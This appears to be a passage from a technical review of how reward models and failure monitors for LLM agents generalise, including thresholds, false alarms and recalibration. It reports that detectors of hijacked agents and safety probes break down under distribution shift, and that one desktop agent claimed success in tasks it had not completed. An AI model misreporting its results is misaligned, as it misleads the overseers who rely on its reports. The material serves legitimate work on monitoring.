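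*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) predicts failure from patterns in an agent's behaviour, such as the order of its actions, instead of using a PRM. When tested on SWE-agent, a set of runs by coding agents, a predictor trained on the same set had an AUROC of 0.780, and one trained on SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, had 0.715. A predictor trained on three other sets together, including airline and retail customer service, had 0.765. In this case, varied training data almost made up for the lack of SWE-agent runs.

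*AgentRM* (2025) suggests that a separate reward model transfers to new tasks better than a trained agent does. Training an agent on one kind of task made it much worse at others, but using a reward model trained on one kind of task to guide an unchanged agent mostly improved performance on the others. The paper's explanation is that a trained agent may overfit to the action sequences it has seen and suppress valid new ones.

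### Verifiers and models they haven't seen

*Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning* (Sohn, Sternal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one verifier could guide several models. The verifier has 4 billion parameters, looks up medical documents before scoring each step, and was trained only on solutions written by Qwen3-4B. While a model answers a question, the system keeps four partial solutions, generates 16 possible next steps for each, and continues with the four extended solutions that have the highest total scores. The table shows accuracy on MedQA's medical exam questions.

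| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (source of the training data) | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.0% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4% | 31.9% | 54.1% |

The largest improvement was 25.7 percentage points, not 25.7 per cent as the abstract says, and the smallest model's accuracy nearly doubled. The verifier also helped Qwen3-4B on six other sets of medical questions, beating the best alternative by 0.4 to 7.4 points.

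Sohn and colleagues say that the verifier generalizes to both larger and smaller models. However, the only larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on MedQA by itself than Qwen3-4B, the model the verifier had learned from. None of the unseen models was therefore better at the task than Qwen3-4B.

These results also wouldn't reveal a verifier that overestimated a weak model throughout, because the search only ranks partial solutions by the same model.

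A verifier may be less accurate on an agent that is better than the ones it was trained on. As agents improve, the obvious mistakes probably disappear first, so the remaining mistakes are harder to detect. A strong agent may also take an unfamiliar route that the verifier scores low.

The few results for stronger models are still positive. The reward model in *AgentRM* was trained on runs by LLaMA-3-8B and improved LLaMA-3-70B by 12.6 points. *Med-PRM*, an earlier PRM for medicine, also worked with Meerkat, a strong medical model, and together they scored above 80 per cent on MedQA. VersaPRM was trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and slightly improved the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 on law questions, although there were only 145 of them. These tests measure task performance when the reward model guides or selects the work, not how often a fixed threshold would interrupt a good run.

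### Fixed thresholds on new tasks

Hardly any studies seem to set a threshold on a trained PRM's step scores for one tool-using agent and then measure false alarms on other tasks. The closest result for PRMs comes from the larger Skywork model on ProcessBench. With a threshold chosen on grade-school problems, its false alarm rate was about four times as high on OlympiadBench as on those problems.

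Several studies have measured this for other kinds of monitors. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes that read a language model's internal activations to detect whether it is complying with a request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents under an attacker's control, and *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an agent guardrail that compares texts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. *Unimodal Shortcuts* used safety probes for models that read images and text.

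| Monitor | What changed | False alarms in calibration, or the target | False alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance probe | Subject area | 5% | Median 7%, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| Hijack detector "LR-C" | Subject area | 12–32% | 50–72% |
| Text guardrail, model "Luna" | Request templates and source formats | 0 of 192 | 7.8% |
| Text guardrail, model "Sol" | Request templates and source formats | 0 of 192 | 35.9% |
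| Activation probe on AgentDojo | Calibration cases to test cases | 10% | 18.7% |
| Image-and-text probe | Benchmark | 5% | Up to 79.5% |

These monitors look for attacks, compliance or unsafe content rather than faulty steps, so the figures don't predict how a PRM would perform. They do show that, after the same kind of change, a new threshold can help one monitor much more than another. The compliance probe still ranked well in all 380 pairs of subject areas, with an AUROC of at least 0.79, so a new threshold could recover much of the lost performance. The image-and-text probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even with the best threshold that kept false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught only 7 to 15 per cent of the unsafe cases, so it would have needed retraining.

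The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Another hijack detector's false alarm rate rose from 0.1 per cent to between 5 and 11 per cent on medical, coding and web tasks. On banking and email tasks, the share of attacks it caught fell instead, to 35 and 62 per cent. A third detector's threshold carried over in four of the five areas.

The AgentDojo result suggests that a threshold can fail even when operators think their tasks haven't changed. The threshold was set using 100 negative calibration cases, and an upper estimate of its false alarm rate was 8.9 per cent. About 4 false alarms were expected in the 75 negative test cases, but there were 14. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 500, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases even though both came from the same benchmark.

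### A fixed threshold on a new agent

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined what happens when the agent changes but the tasks stay the same. The data was 4,989 runs by ten models on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. One predictor estimated the probability that a run would succeed, another estimated the probability that it would fail, and the system stopped the run as soon as either probability reached 0.95. For each model, Cao trained the predictors on the other models' runs and compared the predictors' confidence at the stopping point with the actual results.

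The predictors' errors were similar for most models. When Cao applied the same predictor to two unseen models, its errors on them differed by a median of 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. In two clear exceptions, the predictor was about 14 points too confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed and about 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. If runs were stopped at a 0.95 confidence of failure, an 11-point error would mean that 16 per cent of them would have succeeded, instead of 5 per cent.

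An average over all ten models would have made both errors look small. A threshold that worked for several agents may therefore be unsafe for a new one.

Cao also tried to reproduce the two errors on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. For GPT-5 mini, the success predictor never reached 0.95, so Cao couldn't measure the error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the error didn't meet the criterion Cao had set in advance. The two errors may therefore be specific to SWE-bench Verified. The study measures how often the predictions were right when they stopped a run, but not what share of all successful runs they would have interrupted.

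### What to refit after a change

Different changes affect different parts of the system:

| Change | Measure or fit again | What the operator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of task | Ranking, calibration, threshold, effect of the intervention | The verifier, if it still ranks runs well |
| New agent model | The same | The verifier, if it still ranks runs well |
| New verifier, or a new prompt for it | Ranking, calibration, threshold | Recorded runs, their outcomes, and the results of interventions tried at particular prefixes |
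| New intervention | Recovery and disruption rates, and the threshold with the highest net gain | The verifier, its calibration, and any threshold chosen only to limit false alarms |

Changing the verifier takes the least work of these changes, because the new one can rescore the old runs. Changing the agent's model requires new runs and affects calibration even if the tasks stay the same. The effect of the intervention also has to be remeasured. The critic that did harm on question answering sometimes helped on ALFWorld with the same agent.

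Sometimes a simple correction is enough. If an agent's success rate changes from π to π′, but successful runs still get the same kinds of scores as before and so do failing runs, a calibrated probability r becomes r′, where

r′/(1 − r′) = r/(1 − r) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

For example, if the agent's success rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent, a run that used to have a 40 per cent chance of success now has a 64 per cent chance. The threshold for false alarms can stay the same. Cao made this kind of correction using the new agents' real success rates, but the two large errors remained, so the scores of successful or failing runs had probably changed as well.

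The first thing to check is whether the scores still rank successful runs above failing ones, because a new threshold won't help if the AUROC has fallen close to 0.5. With 50 successful and 50 failing runs, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045, so the airline could distinguish it from 0.65 but not from 0.75.

The airline can then count how many of the new successful runs set off the old alarm. If the false alarm rate is still 5 per cent, there is about a 4 per cent chance of six or more false alarms in 50 successful runs. But if the rate has risen to 13 per cent, as in the hotel example, the airline would see six or more only about two times in three, so seeing fewer than six doesn't rule out a serious increase.

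To choose a new threshold, the airline needs the lowest score from each successful run on the new tasks or by the new agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that predicting failures on a new agent takes 16 to 160 labelled runs. A sample at the low end may be enough to rank runs, but limiting false alarms to 10 per cent with E-valuator's safety margin takes at least 49 successful runs for the threshold alone.

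Choosing the threshold that sets off the alarm in the same share of runs as before avoids labelling, but the threshold can be wrong if the new agent fails more or less often. In the flight example, if half the runs fail, the alarm goes off in 22 per cent of all runs. Suppose a new agent fails in only 20 per cent of runs, and its successful and failing runs get the same scores as before. The old threshold of 0.4 is still right, but keeping the alarm at 22 per cent of runs would raise the threshold to about 0.49 and the false alarm rate from 5 to about 12 per cent.

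The study of hijacked agents tried this method with 200 unlabelled runs. It reduced the LR-C detector's false alarm rate from 50–72 per cent to an average of 22–31 per cent, which was still high. Another detector then caught only 12–27 per cent of attacks, in a calculation where 2 per cent of runs were attacks.

Using the agent's own reports as labels is also risky. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. Calibrating its guarantee on false alarms takes only successful runs, though they note that the calibration must be repeated when conditions change. Their agent claimed success in 331 of 361 tasks but had fully completed only 267 (81 per cent) of those 331.

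If the airline counted every claimed success as a real one, about a fifth of its "successful" runs would be failures with low scores. In the flight example, a target of 5 per cent false alarms would then give a threshold of about 0.30 instead of 0.40, and the alarm would catch 20 per cent of failures instead of 39. Customers would notice no extra interruptions, so the mistake could go undetected for a long time. The airline should check the actual bookings instead.

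The airline could record the alarm's warnings without acting on them until it has enough checked runs. It could also ask the customer to confirm every call that is hard to reverse, whatever the score.
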